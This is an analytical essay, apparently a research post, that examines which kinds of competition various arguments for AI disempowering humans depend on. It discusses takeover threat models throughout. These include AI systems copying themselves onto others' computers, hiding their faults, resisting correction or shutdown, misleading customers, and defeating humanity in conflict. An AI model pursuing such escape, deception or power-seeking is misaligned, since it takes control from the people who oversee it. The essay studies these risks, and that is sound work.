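| Economy | Most labour and most spending | Firms that pay them and make what they want | Income and demand come increasingly from AI activity |
| Culture | Nearly all creation, sharing and interpretation | Ideas that mostly do their followers some good, or at least don't destroy them | Ideas can spread without benefiting any human group |
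| State | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Schools, rights, and officials who can refuse orders | Governments can function without the public's cooperation |

Workers have received around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. People can buy coffee because they do work that others will pay for. If AI does that work, the money no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to produce what workers want.

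Besides the pressure to drop oversight, Kulveit and colleagues name several reasons for firms to prefer AI. AI is easy to copy, whereas human expertise takes years to acquire. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for software. And people who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, which leaves employers with even less choice.

In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but control less and less of what happens. Suppose consumers buy 70 of the 100 units an economy produces. If output then grows tenfold and consumers buy 105 units, they have 50% more than before, but their share of output has fallen from 70% to about 10%. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, because AI activity drives up the price of land and energy or because producing food for humans is no longer profitable. This also requires competition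 for scarce resources.

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas and customs that compete to spread. Some are harmful, but the harm has so far been limited because an ideology that destroyed its followers would have nobody left to pass it on. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most content, that limit would disappear.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. But people wrote and shared those stories, so Sydney is hardly an example of culture without humans.

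Competition is also less harsh between people than between firms. A person who prefers human friends to an endlessly patient AI companion doesn't go bankrupt. The disadvantage is more like that of refusing to own a phone, which grows as more of one's friends use one.

Governments have historically needed educated taxpayers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to work. AI could provide revenue, surveillance and force instead of people. States that earn most of their money from oil already depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues treat them as a partial precedent.

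Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to draft and interpret laws. Competition between states adds to the pressure to use AI, since a country that keeps people in its defence and administration may fear falling behind one that replaces them with AI.

A government can take its citizens less seriously when it depends less on their taxes, even if it isn't hostile to them. Suppose repression would halve what citizens pay in tax. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from citizens would lose 40% of its income, while one that gets 5% from citizens and the rest from AI companies would lose 2.5%. But votes also keep governments responsive. Politicians in many democracies court retired people, who vote but do little paid work and no military service. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that this responsiveness developed in states that needed most of their citizens,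 but they don't estimate how long it would last once that need was gone.

### How losses spread

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy state would restrain an unhealthy economy, partly because institutions can influence each other as effectively for bad purposes as for good ones. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape legislation and public attitudes. AI companies could do the same, and many of the largest social media platforms already belong to companies that invest heavily in AI.

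Fixing one problem can also create another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Nobody is poor, but people now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If it later cuts the payments, they can't threaten to strike, and automated policing may make protest difficult. Asking the state to protect culture from AI would similarly give officials more control over what citizens read.

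Institutions of all kinds have reasons to automate at the same time. Companies do it to save money, ministries to work faster and armies to keep up with their enemies, so there may be no institution left that has not automated and can correct the others.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing human disempowerment, which they say could plausibly end in extinction. They don't give a probability, but they quote Critch's 2024 guess that there was a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. That figure isn't based on a model or data set. It is easier to believe that lost jobs would weaken people's political influence than that weak influence would lead to extinction, which requires somebody or something to take what people need to live.

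### Instrumental succession

Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose influence, while Estep's *Instrumental succession* (2026) focuses more on how AI systems could gain it. Bostrom and Omohundro expected an AI with a fixed final goal to protect itself, improve itself and gather resources. Estep points out that today's language models have no such goal and mostly serve the passing goals of their users. However, AI companies already do these three things for their models by guarding them against theft and copying, working to make them more capable, and buying chips and energy to run them.

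Estep argues that as companies delegate this work to AI, the tendency to protect and expand the AI will gradually pass from the owners to the AI itself. Estep compares this to a car with both a human driver and a self-driving system. The system copies the driver and takes over more and more of the driving, until the steering wheel no longer does anything.

The main evidence is from Anthropic, where Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's new code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Engineers there now mostly direct and review Claude's work. These figures measure how much of the code Claude writes, but they don't show who decides what to build. Running a company's security because the owner asked it to does not make an AI system an agent that would resist the owner. Showing that agency had moved from people to AI would require cases in which people tried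 to take back control of a decision and couldn't.

Estep suggests ending the race by helping the major AI systems merge into one coordinated global system and helping humans merge with AI. That would remove the competitors but go against Goldstein's advice to keep AI designs diverse.

### Can owners and voters still give orders?

If AI obeys its owners, they can order it to keep human managers or to protect farmland. Competition would prevent this only if it were ruinously expensive, which it often wouldn't be. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 20% a year while the other grows by 19% because it spends the difference on human oversight. After 50 years the second company is still about two thirds the size of the first. Such a small sacrifice would be fatal only where small differences decide who survives, as they might in a price war or an arms race.

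Owning assets now may not be enough to keep control later. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The example suggests that people whose wealth is in houses or old industries could lose power too. It applies less to people who own the AI, since the entrepreneurs who displaced the aristocracy did gain control. Most people own little of either kind of asset, so AI that obeys its owners could leave a few of them in charge and everyone else disempowered.

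Voters could use the state to overrule the owners. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and for including only feedback loops that make matters worse. People have also responded to past technologies by organising, protesting and changing direction. Jedlička expects major social conflict over AI, possibly set off just by expectations of what it will do. The American votes against data centres fit this view.

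Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to explain why it might fail. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be badly directed. Opposition is most likely to work early, while governments still need workers and taxpayers. If Jedlička is right, a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely. But a violent conflict over AI could push governments to automate their police and armies sooner.

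### Rules and customers

A law can change every firm's incentives at once. In the payoff table, a fine of more than 15 for dropping oversight would make keeping it the better choice, whatever the other firm did. Both firms would then earn 45 instead of 30, and neither would pay the fine. Firms in such a race therefore have a reason to ask for regulation.

Rules on AI are hard to maintain because the states that make them also compete with each other. In one of Critch's stories, countries with loose rules attract automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI as stopgaps for a similar reason, and also because the more a rule costs a firm, the more the firm gains by evading it.

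This may be too pessimistic about AI development itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American research. The limits would have this effect only while China is behind.

Customers could also reward caution by paying a supervised firm a premium. In the table, a premium worth more than 15 would be enough. Hospitals and banks might well pay it, since they suffer when their software makes mistakes. But buyers can pay only for oversight they can verify, and they have little reason to pay for protection against harm that falls on other people.

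Anthropic has tested this idea for years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety. He also concludes that investing in safety is no longer enough and that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Two months later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it.

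Pausing pretraining for six weeks is a real sacrifice in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If capabilities double every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have been doing, a company that lost six weeks of progress would have about three quarters of the capability it would otherwise have had. But Anthropic did not lose six full weeks, because its other research continued. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) pointed out that the company is also giving up some capabilities progress by moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

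Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated what these and other measures would achieve in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

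| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |
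| A 15% cap on the share of computing used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year until AI research rapidly accelerates itself |

Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. All these estimates are medians or rough guesses from models of a process that nobody has observed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 14-day waiting period would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

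The delay counts against the strongest version of the competitive argument, that no firm can hold back at all. It also suggests that a firm under pressure chooses a form of restraint that sets it back only slightly. It is not yet clear whether even this much restraint will lose Anthropic customers or whether competitors will follow, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development. Anthropic's own continuing research is enough to explain the small estimate, so the estimate is not evidence that competitors cancelled out the delay. If the extra six weeks make the model harder to steal or better aligned, they will have served their purpose even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

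Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would stop AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China, but would resume it, as slowly as possible, if China seemed determined to race anyway.

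## Which kind of competition each risk argument needs

Some people who fear that AI will outcompete humans expect it to seize power. Others expect it to obey its owners and still leave most people poor or powerless. The two groups' arguments depend on different kinds of competition.

### Removing one contest at a time

We can test which kinds of competition an argument depends on by removing each one in turn. For example, we can assume that AI never takes anybody's job and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument *needs* competition for wages. If the conclusion still follows but has less support, that competition is *helpful*. If the conclusion has as much support as before, that competition is *irrelevant*.

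Here are five common arguments, in a sentence each:

- *Second species*: humans control the fate of gorillas because humans are more intelligent, so a more intelligent AI would control ours.
- *Takeover*: misaligned AI agents will seek power over people and get it.
- *Evolutionary*: competition favours AI systems that put their own spread first, until people lose control of them.
- *Gradual disempowerment*: economies, cultures and states will stop serving people once they no longer need them.
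- *Mass poverty*: AI will work so cheaply that most people cannot earn a living.

| Argument | Wages | Selection | Resources | Conflict | Users and non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second species | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
| Takeover | Helpful | Helpful | Needed | Needed | Helpful |
| Evolutionary | Irrelevant | Needed | Helpful; needed if there is no conflict | Helpful; needed if AI takes nothing people live on | Helpful |
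| Gradual disempowerment | Needed, though pay need not fall | Helpful | Helpful | Helpful | Needed |
| Mass poverty | Needed | Irrelevant | Needed if the poverty is to last | Irrelevant | Helpful |

### The comparison with gorillas

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", in a passage that *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes. Russell calls the danger of ending up in the same position the *gorilla problem*. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls it the *second species argument*. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* gives it three premises:

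1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to ours, humans will therefore lose control over the future.
3. AI will be that species.

Humans have harmed other apes mainly by taking their land. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), use orangutans as an example in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that most people wish orangutans well, but people destroy their forests anyway because they want the land for something else. People have also hunted apes, and have protected some of them in reserves. The competition was for land rather than jobs, and apes lost because they couldn't stop people from taking it.

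AI Impacts supports the first premise partly by noting that humans usually get their way when they and other animals want the same land. But the second premise covers only abilities, and links intelligence to dominance without specifying what the two species would compete for or how one would win.

Greater intelligence is weak evidence that one group will dominate another if the two are not competing. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not obviously dominated them. Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar point in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*: chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

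Defenders could reply that human intelligence is unusually general. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes the usual view of intelligence, which it challenges, as the idea that other animals have abilities suited to particular problems, whereas humans can adapt any niche to themselves. An elephant has no use for most of what a moth needs, but people can turn a rainforest into a farm. An AI with general abilities could likewise find a use for almost anything people need. But it would also need goals that gave it a reason to acquire those things. Ngo adds in the report's conclusion that humans succeeded because of their "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as their intelligence.

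The argument also needs conflict, because people can defend their land in ways that apes can't. Unlike chimpanzees, which did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, people decide how to build and train AI. Carlsmith considers this advantage more important than the example of the mice.

Another objection is that humans owe their dominance to culture, the knowledge they store and pass on, rather than to individual intelligence. Carlsmith suggests that a single human without education or help would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. But AI systems learn from what humans have written, and Ngo expects them to learn from one another too, which makes this objection less reassuring.

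Ngo's full version of the second species argument fills most of the gap. Ngo argues that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will be agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours, and that they will therefore gain control. Ngo is most confident in the first claim and least confident in the second. Whether AI gains control depends on how fast it develops, how well people understand it, how tightly they restrict its use and how well they cooperate. These additions turn the second species argument into a takeover argument, which the comparison with gorillas only illustrates.

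### The takeover argument

Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or political strategy. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. The argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and Carlsmith gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

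1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion in damage (65%).
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
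6. The result will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying these gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The first number now looks too low, given how well AI already performs at research and hacking, but raising it to 100% would only increase the original 5% to about 8%.

In premise 5, AI outcompetes people. Carlsmith stresses how large a step it is from a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, to permanent control by AI. People might respond to smaller disasters with recalls, new laws or international bans, as they have held back from human cloning. Anyone who accepts Carlsmith's other numbers but assumes that AI seeking power always gains permanent control would put the risk at 13% instead of 5%, overestimating it by a factor of 2.5.

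Yudkowsky and Soares are far more pessimistic. In AI Frontiers' summary, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and don't understand the result well enough to choose its goals.
2. Training produces preferences that only loosely match what developers rewarded. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and humans went on to invent sweeteners that provide none.
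3. A superintelligent AI will pursue its strange goals persistently and use whatever resources help, without needing to hate anyone.
4. If people get in its way, they will lose, just as they lose to the chess program Stockfish.

MIRI's *The Problem* says the institute's research leaders would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. They disagree with Carlsmith much more about the odds than about the kind of competition. The book's chapter on the outcome, "We'd Lose", covers how AI could beat humanity in a fight, among other topics, according to the book website's *Resources for Chapter 6*.

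The book uses evolution as an analogy for training, so its argument would stand even if AI systems never competed with one another to reproduce. Selection can still strengthen the argument. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* points out that even after developers learn to make safe systems, those systems might lose out to cheaper or more profitable ones.

### Why a takeover needs both conflict and resources

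To take power from humans permanently, an AI must be able to overcome their resistance, even if its strength is so obvious that nobody resists. AI Impacts describes one route in which AI destroys humanity quickly and another in which it gradually accumulates power and resources. Carlsmith also thinks an AI system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling useful services. But people would probably try at some point to tax, restrict or switch off such a system, and if they could always succeed, their loss of power would not be permanent.

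The need for resources is less obvious. MIRI gives three reasons why a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would wipe people out: it could use the resources they live on, it might see them as competitors, and its rapidly growing industry could make the Earth too hot for them as a side effect. The second reason is also partly about resources. MIRI's worry is that people could build another superintelligence, and the book website's *Instrumental Convergence* says the first AI would want to prevent this because a rival could destroy it or force it to share the universe's resources.

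AI systems would also need resources to win. Carlsmith's list of possible routes to power includes computing capacity, money and automated factories. An AI that could not acquire any of these would have little chance against the people who control them.

Competition for jobs would make a takeover easier, because an AI could control factories without paying, deceiving or threatening human workers. Competition between users would also make it easier, which Carlsmith illustrates with an imaginary breed of super-intelligent chimpanzees. If the chimpanzees could design vaccines and help win elections, companies and politicians that refused to use them would lose to those that did, and the chimpanzees would get more and more chances to seize power. The argument doesn't depend on this pressure, because a company without competitors might still release a dangerous system to make money.

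### What "outcompete" hides in the takeover argument

Here, "outcompete" includes two unstated premises, one of which is about motive. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* defends the takeover argument but acknowledges that ordinary instrumental convergence isn't enough. The argument needs *catastrophic* instrumental convergence, meaning that a wide variety of goals would lead AI systems to kill everyone if they had the opportunity. This is close to Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity.

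Yudkowsky and Soares try to supply the premise by arguing that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, including those that people need to survive. Trade might not protect people. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people can produce as much as a superintelligence could with the same sunlight. Suppose the land and energy that support a person are worth $5 a day to an AI, and the person's work is worth $1. The AI gains from trade if it can't take the land and energy, but it gains more by taking them. This would explain why an AI that doesn't care about people might want to displace them, but it doesn't show that AI systems won't care about people.

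The other premise is that the AI would win. The comparison with Stockfish shows that someone can predict the winner without predicting the moves. But both players in chess start with the same pieces, and an engine that started with only its king could never win. AI Impacts argues more generally that power depends on many things besides intelligence, and that AI systems may start with few of them. It also argues that the fair comparison is between AI systems and people who have AI of their own.

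Defenders have offered two ways to fill this gap. MIRI relies on technology, and imagines a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, which would give them about 200 years of thinking in a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer tests and to work with small machines that they can test quickly. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* relies more on the number of AI systems. It argues that even systems no more capable than humans could win if they quickly came to rival humanity in population and resources. That would require a great many computers, so people might have more warning than in MIRI's scenario.

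### Selection without runaway copying

Hendrycks's evolutionary argument needs selection, but not AI systems that reproduce without human choice. People could approve every copy and still spread a trait they can't see, such as a tendency to mislead customers.

The argument holds only if people's choices no longer keep AI systems in check. If a company discovers the trait and can still withdraw the system, it may lose some money, but humanity keeps control. Systems could escape this check by copying themselves onto other people's computers, hiding their faults well, or becoming something a company can no longer manage without.

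Competition between companies makes AI harder to restrain, but even if a single company had built every AI system, those that escaped and copied themselves would still undergo selection. Competition for wages is irrelevant because an AI product can spread as easily by helping workers as by replacing them.

The word "outcompete" makes it easy to miss the step from AI systems beating one another to AI systems harming people. The argument needs either competition for resources or conflict to explain that step, but it doesn't need both. Its defenders would have to show that the traits that help AI systems spread also make them take what people need or resist correction. They could begin by testing whether the agents customers prefer are harder to correct than the ones customers reject.

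### Lost pay and lost bargaining power

Gradual disempowerment requires AI to take over people's work, but it doesn't require wages to fall. Suppose an economy produces 100 and its workers earn 60. A general strike would stop almost all production. AI then raises output to 10,000, and the workers' total pay rises by a third, to 80. A general strike would now reduce output by only about 80, or 0.8%.

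Low pay alone wouldn't be enough for the argument either. Badly paid farm workers would have considerable bargaining power if they went on strike together and nobody else could harvest the food.

The argument also depends on competition between people who use AI and people who don't. If firms and governments could keep people in charge without putting themselves at a disadvantage, those that wanted to would do so. Conflict with AI systems would make the loss of influence harder to reverse, but even if no AI resisted, people might fail to reverse it because they couldn't agree on what to do or couldn't run the economy without AI.

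The argument tacitly assumes that people who lose their bargaining power at work will also permanently lose their political power. Kulveit and colleagues support this assumption with their account of why institutions have served people so far. Evidence that established democracies neglect citizens whose work and taxes they can do without would make it more convincing. The political influence of retired people is some evidence against the assumption. Jedlička points out that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted AI progress.

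### Is mass poverty an existential risk?

*On comparative advantage and AGI* states the argument from falling wages, which is that no economic law guarantees enough jobs for everyone who wants one, or that those jobs will pay more than some minimum. This argument needs competition for wages, but it doesn't need AI systems to evolve or fight anyone. For poverty among workers in general to last, it also needs competition for resources, since in Restrepo's model average wages hold up unless something other than labour and computing power is scarce.

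Even if the argument is right, the outcome it describes isn't by itself an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines such a catastrophe roughly as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. Poverty for billions would be a disaster, but it would fit this definition only if it were practically irreversible or led to something that was. Poverty has often been reversed, since most people in the past were very poor by today's standards and many of their descendants are not.

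Workers who lose their wages also need not be poor if they own property or others support them. The claim that AI will "outcompete" workers leaves unstated the premise that nobody will ever support those without property. Defenders of the claim could justify that premise with a political argument, for instance that the owners of AI will become too powerful to tax. If a few owners kept everyone else poor forever, that might well count as an existential catastrophe. But the argument would then depend on the owners keeping their power permanently, and would be much closer to gradual disempowerment than to a claim about wages.

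### When the contests reinforce one another

One objection to the removal test is that it understates the danger, because these contests would happen together and each could make the others worse. Kulveit and colleagues say their work generalises earlier research on how AI might affect particular parts of society in isolation. MIRI makes a related point about takeover, that AI will become harder and more expensive to shut down as the economy depends on it more.

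The reply is right that a contest can account for most of the risk even if the argument doesn't need it. Suppose AI systems that turned against people would have a 5% chance of winning while people ran the power stations and factories, and a 30% chance once AI ran them. If there is a 50% chance that AI has taken over those jobs by then, the AI systems' overall chance of winning is 17.5%. Without competition for jobs, it would be 5%. The takeover argument doesn't need competition for jobs, since some risk remains without it, but in this example that competition more than triples the risk.

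Removing one contest at a time can also mislead when either of two contests would be enough to cause the harm. If AI systems could acquire farmland either by outbidding people or by seizing it, people could still go hungry even if one of these contests were removed. The evolutionary argument has this structure, and removing contests in pairs as well as one at a time solves the problem.

But contests can also weaken one another. Widespread job losses might lead voters to restrict AI before it could run the power stations. A failed attempt by AI systems to seize resources could also lead to restrictions. Carlsmith expects frightening failures to produce much stronger responses than seem possible today. Anyone who argues that the contests reinforce one another therefore has to show, for each connection, that the dangerous effect is larger than the protective one.

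Readers can also count the same danger twice, because different arguments often describe the same scenario in different terms, as Grace and Young warn. If the second species and takeover arguments each support a 10% estimate for the risk of the same catastrophe, the total risk is still 10%.

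## Whether evidence about one kind of competition supports another

Writers who argue that AI could end human control of the world often begin with something easier to measure, such as lost jobs or test scores. Their argument then needs a *bridging premise*, a claim that connects evidence about one kind of competition to a conclusion about another. For example, anyone who argues from falling wages to starvation assumes that people can eat only what their wages will buy. Writers rarely state these premises, but we can test several of them against history.

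### From better performance to lower wages

To conclude that people will earn less for a task because AI does it better, one has to assume that buyers care only about the result. If they do, nobody can charge more for the work than it costs to have AI do it.

The assumption is false in professional chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and an ordinary phone can now beat any grandmaster. Yet in 2024 Ding Liren and Gukesh Dommaraju played for the world title and a $2.5 million prize fund. Engines have their own championships, played at a much higher standard, but hardly anyone pays to watch them because spectators want to see a person find the right move under pressure.

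Still, chess players may have lost something. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for $3 million in 1990, about $7 million in 2024 prices, when no engine could beat them. The drop since then may have more to do with sponsors than with engines. But engines have already outcompeted people where the customer wants only the best move. An amateur who might once have paid a strong player to analyse a game can now get better analysis for free.

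A farmer who needs a ploughed field is that second kind of customer. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, cites a 1943 study from the American South in which using tractors instead of mules cut operating costs per acre by up to 50% for some jobs. Savings of that size were reason enough for farmers to switch, even though the tractor wasn't a hundred times better than a mule.

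Most occupations include some tasks where buyers want only the result and others where they care who does the work. A patient may want a human doctor to explain a diagnosis but not care who reads the scan. Test scores are therefore reasonable evidence about pay for the parts of a job where buyers want only the result and can easily check it, but poor evidence about pay for the rest. The drop in hiring of young people into occupations exposed to AI fits this, because beginners tend to get the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

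### From lost wages to lost lives

Working horses are the standard example of what could happen to workers nobody needs. According to Csorba, American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and fewer than 3.4 million in 1958. From 1920 to 1954, the number of tractors rose from about 246,000 to 4.69 million, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026), a farming news outlet. Farms lost about five animals for every tractor they gained.

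The decline in the number of animals also sped up, from about 3% a year between 1920 and 1940 to 6% in the 1940s and 10% from 1950 to 1958.

At first, the number of horses fell mostly because breeders produced fewer foals. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper article from the 1920s, reported that about half as many foals were born in 1924 as in 1918. Of the horses on farms, 43% were at least ten years old and 11% were under four. If every horse lived for 20 years and breeders halved the number of foals, the population would fall by half over the next 20 years without anyone killing a healthy animal. The population actually fell by 44% between 1920 and 1940.

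Later, slaughter played a larger part. In 1940, about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms became animal food. By 1956 the figure was about 49%, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

Pensioners also live without selling their labour, but their history is very different. About four in five Americans aged 65 and over neither work nor look for work. About 10% of that age group are poor by the official measure, down from 35% in 1959, largely because of public pensions.

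| | Working horses | Pensioners | People whose work AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income without work | None | Pensions, savings, homes | Whatever they own, and whatever governments or relatives give them |
| Political rights | None | Votes and legal protection | The same as now, for as long as those rights have force |
| Who decides how many are born | Their owners | People themselves | People themselves |

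A horse that was no longer needed for work had no savings and no vote, and its owner decided whether it would have foals. People who lose their jobs to AI start out much more like pensioners, who don't work but still have property and rights. Their position would resemble the horse's only if someone took those away, or if they never had any.

The Bengal famine of 1943 killed an estimated two to three million people, many of them landless labourers whose pay had fallen far behind the price of rice. They owned little, and most had no vote. Lost wages could therefore plausibly lead to human deaths, but whether they would depends on conditions, such as owning property or having a vote, that average wages don't measure.

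Pensioners are an imperfect comparison too. Most of them earned their pensions through work, and today's workers pay for those pensions through taxes, partly because they expect to grow old themselves. If AI did all the work, the tax base would be larger, but the money would have to come from the owners of AI. That would require a new political bargain, since the owners might not expect ever to need such support themselves.

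### Why did the horses lose?

*What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok's essay on AI and wages, gives three reasons to think that people will fare better than horses did. One is that engines were near-perfect substitutes for horses, roughly a hundred times better at everything horses did, while AI's advantage over people varies from task to task.

Csorba's figures fit this poorly. In 1956, horse-drawn machines still did about 12% of the planting of corn and cotton, 9% of ordinary ploughing and 5% of mowing, but only 2% of the sowing done with grain drills. Horses lasted longest in light work and on small farms, where a tractor would have stood idle for most of the year. Some of the variation reflects farm size rather than the task, but horses still seem to have kept a comparative advantage in some jobs. Very few horses were kept because of it. On about two thirds of the farms that still used horses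 or mules, the animals worked fewer than ten days a year.

Readers of the essay pointed to other advantages of horses, which find their own fuel, steer themselves and make new horses. One reader argued that how quickly factories could produce engines mattered more. Where engines were even slightly better, manufacturers could make more of them until no work was left for horses. AI systems are even easier to copy, so this part of the comparison counts against Tabarrok's argument.

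The essay's other two reasons are stronger. The first is that a farmer can produce more by driving a tractor, which a horse can't do. The second is that the people who grew richer from mechanised farming spent the money on things horses couldn't provide, whereas the owners of AI may spend some of theirs on human company, care or performance. Both reasons depend on people's position, including whether they own the machines, as much as on their abilities.

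The timing of the horses' decline shows why present wages should offer little comfort. Rising pay in the early years of a technology is weak evidence of what pay will be once the technology can do the remaining tasks. Horses prospered in the early age of steam because railways created more goods to haul to and from stations. Their number on American farms was still near its peak in 1920, some 90 years after the country's first railways opened.

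### From economic usefulness to political power

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people will lose political influence once economies and states no longer need their work. The inference from lost work to lost influence depends on the premise that governments serve their citizens mainly because they need them. Oil states provide a partial test of this premise, since a government funded by oil revenue needs much less from its taxpayers.

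Political scientists call the harm that wealth from natural resources such as oil does to a country's politics or economy the *resource curse*. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews the evidence and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. Of 104 countries that were under authoritarian rule in 1960 or at independence, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic by 2008. Ross also cites a statistical summary of 29 other studies, which found that oil had a clear negative effect on democracy.

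*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) is the main challenge to the claim that natural resources hold back democracy. Countries with oil may differ from others in lasting ways, such as their colonial history, and those differences could be why they are less democratic. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data from as far back as 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy. They also examined 53 states that relied on resources. Most had become more democratic over the years, and they concluded that at most eight might have suffered from a resource curse.

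Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross raised the threshold for significant oil income from $100 to $500 per person, the difference was fivefold. The 53 states had become more democratic, but states without oil had moved further toward democracy.

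Their explanation is that, until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies, and rulers could then use the income to cut taxes and reward supporters. Haber and Menaldo's data set combines about 175 years in which governments rarely got this money with about 30 in which they did.

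Ross thinks bad government tends to reduce oil dependence rather than cause it, because companies avoid exploring in badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign mining investment per square kilometre as developing or former Soviet countries do. If oil had no political effect, we should therefore see less of it under bad governments than under good ones.

In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson find substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule, but write that scholars still disagree about whether a political curse exists at all. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll found that Guyana's recent, enormous oil discovery hadn't transformed the country's politics in the way the theory predicts.

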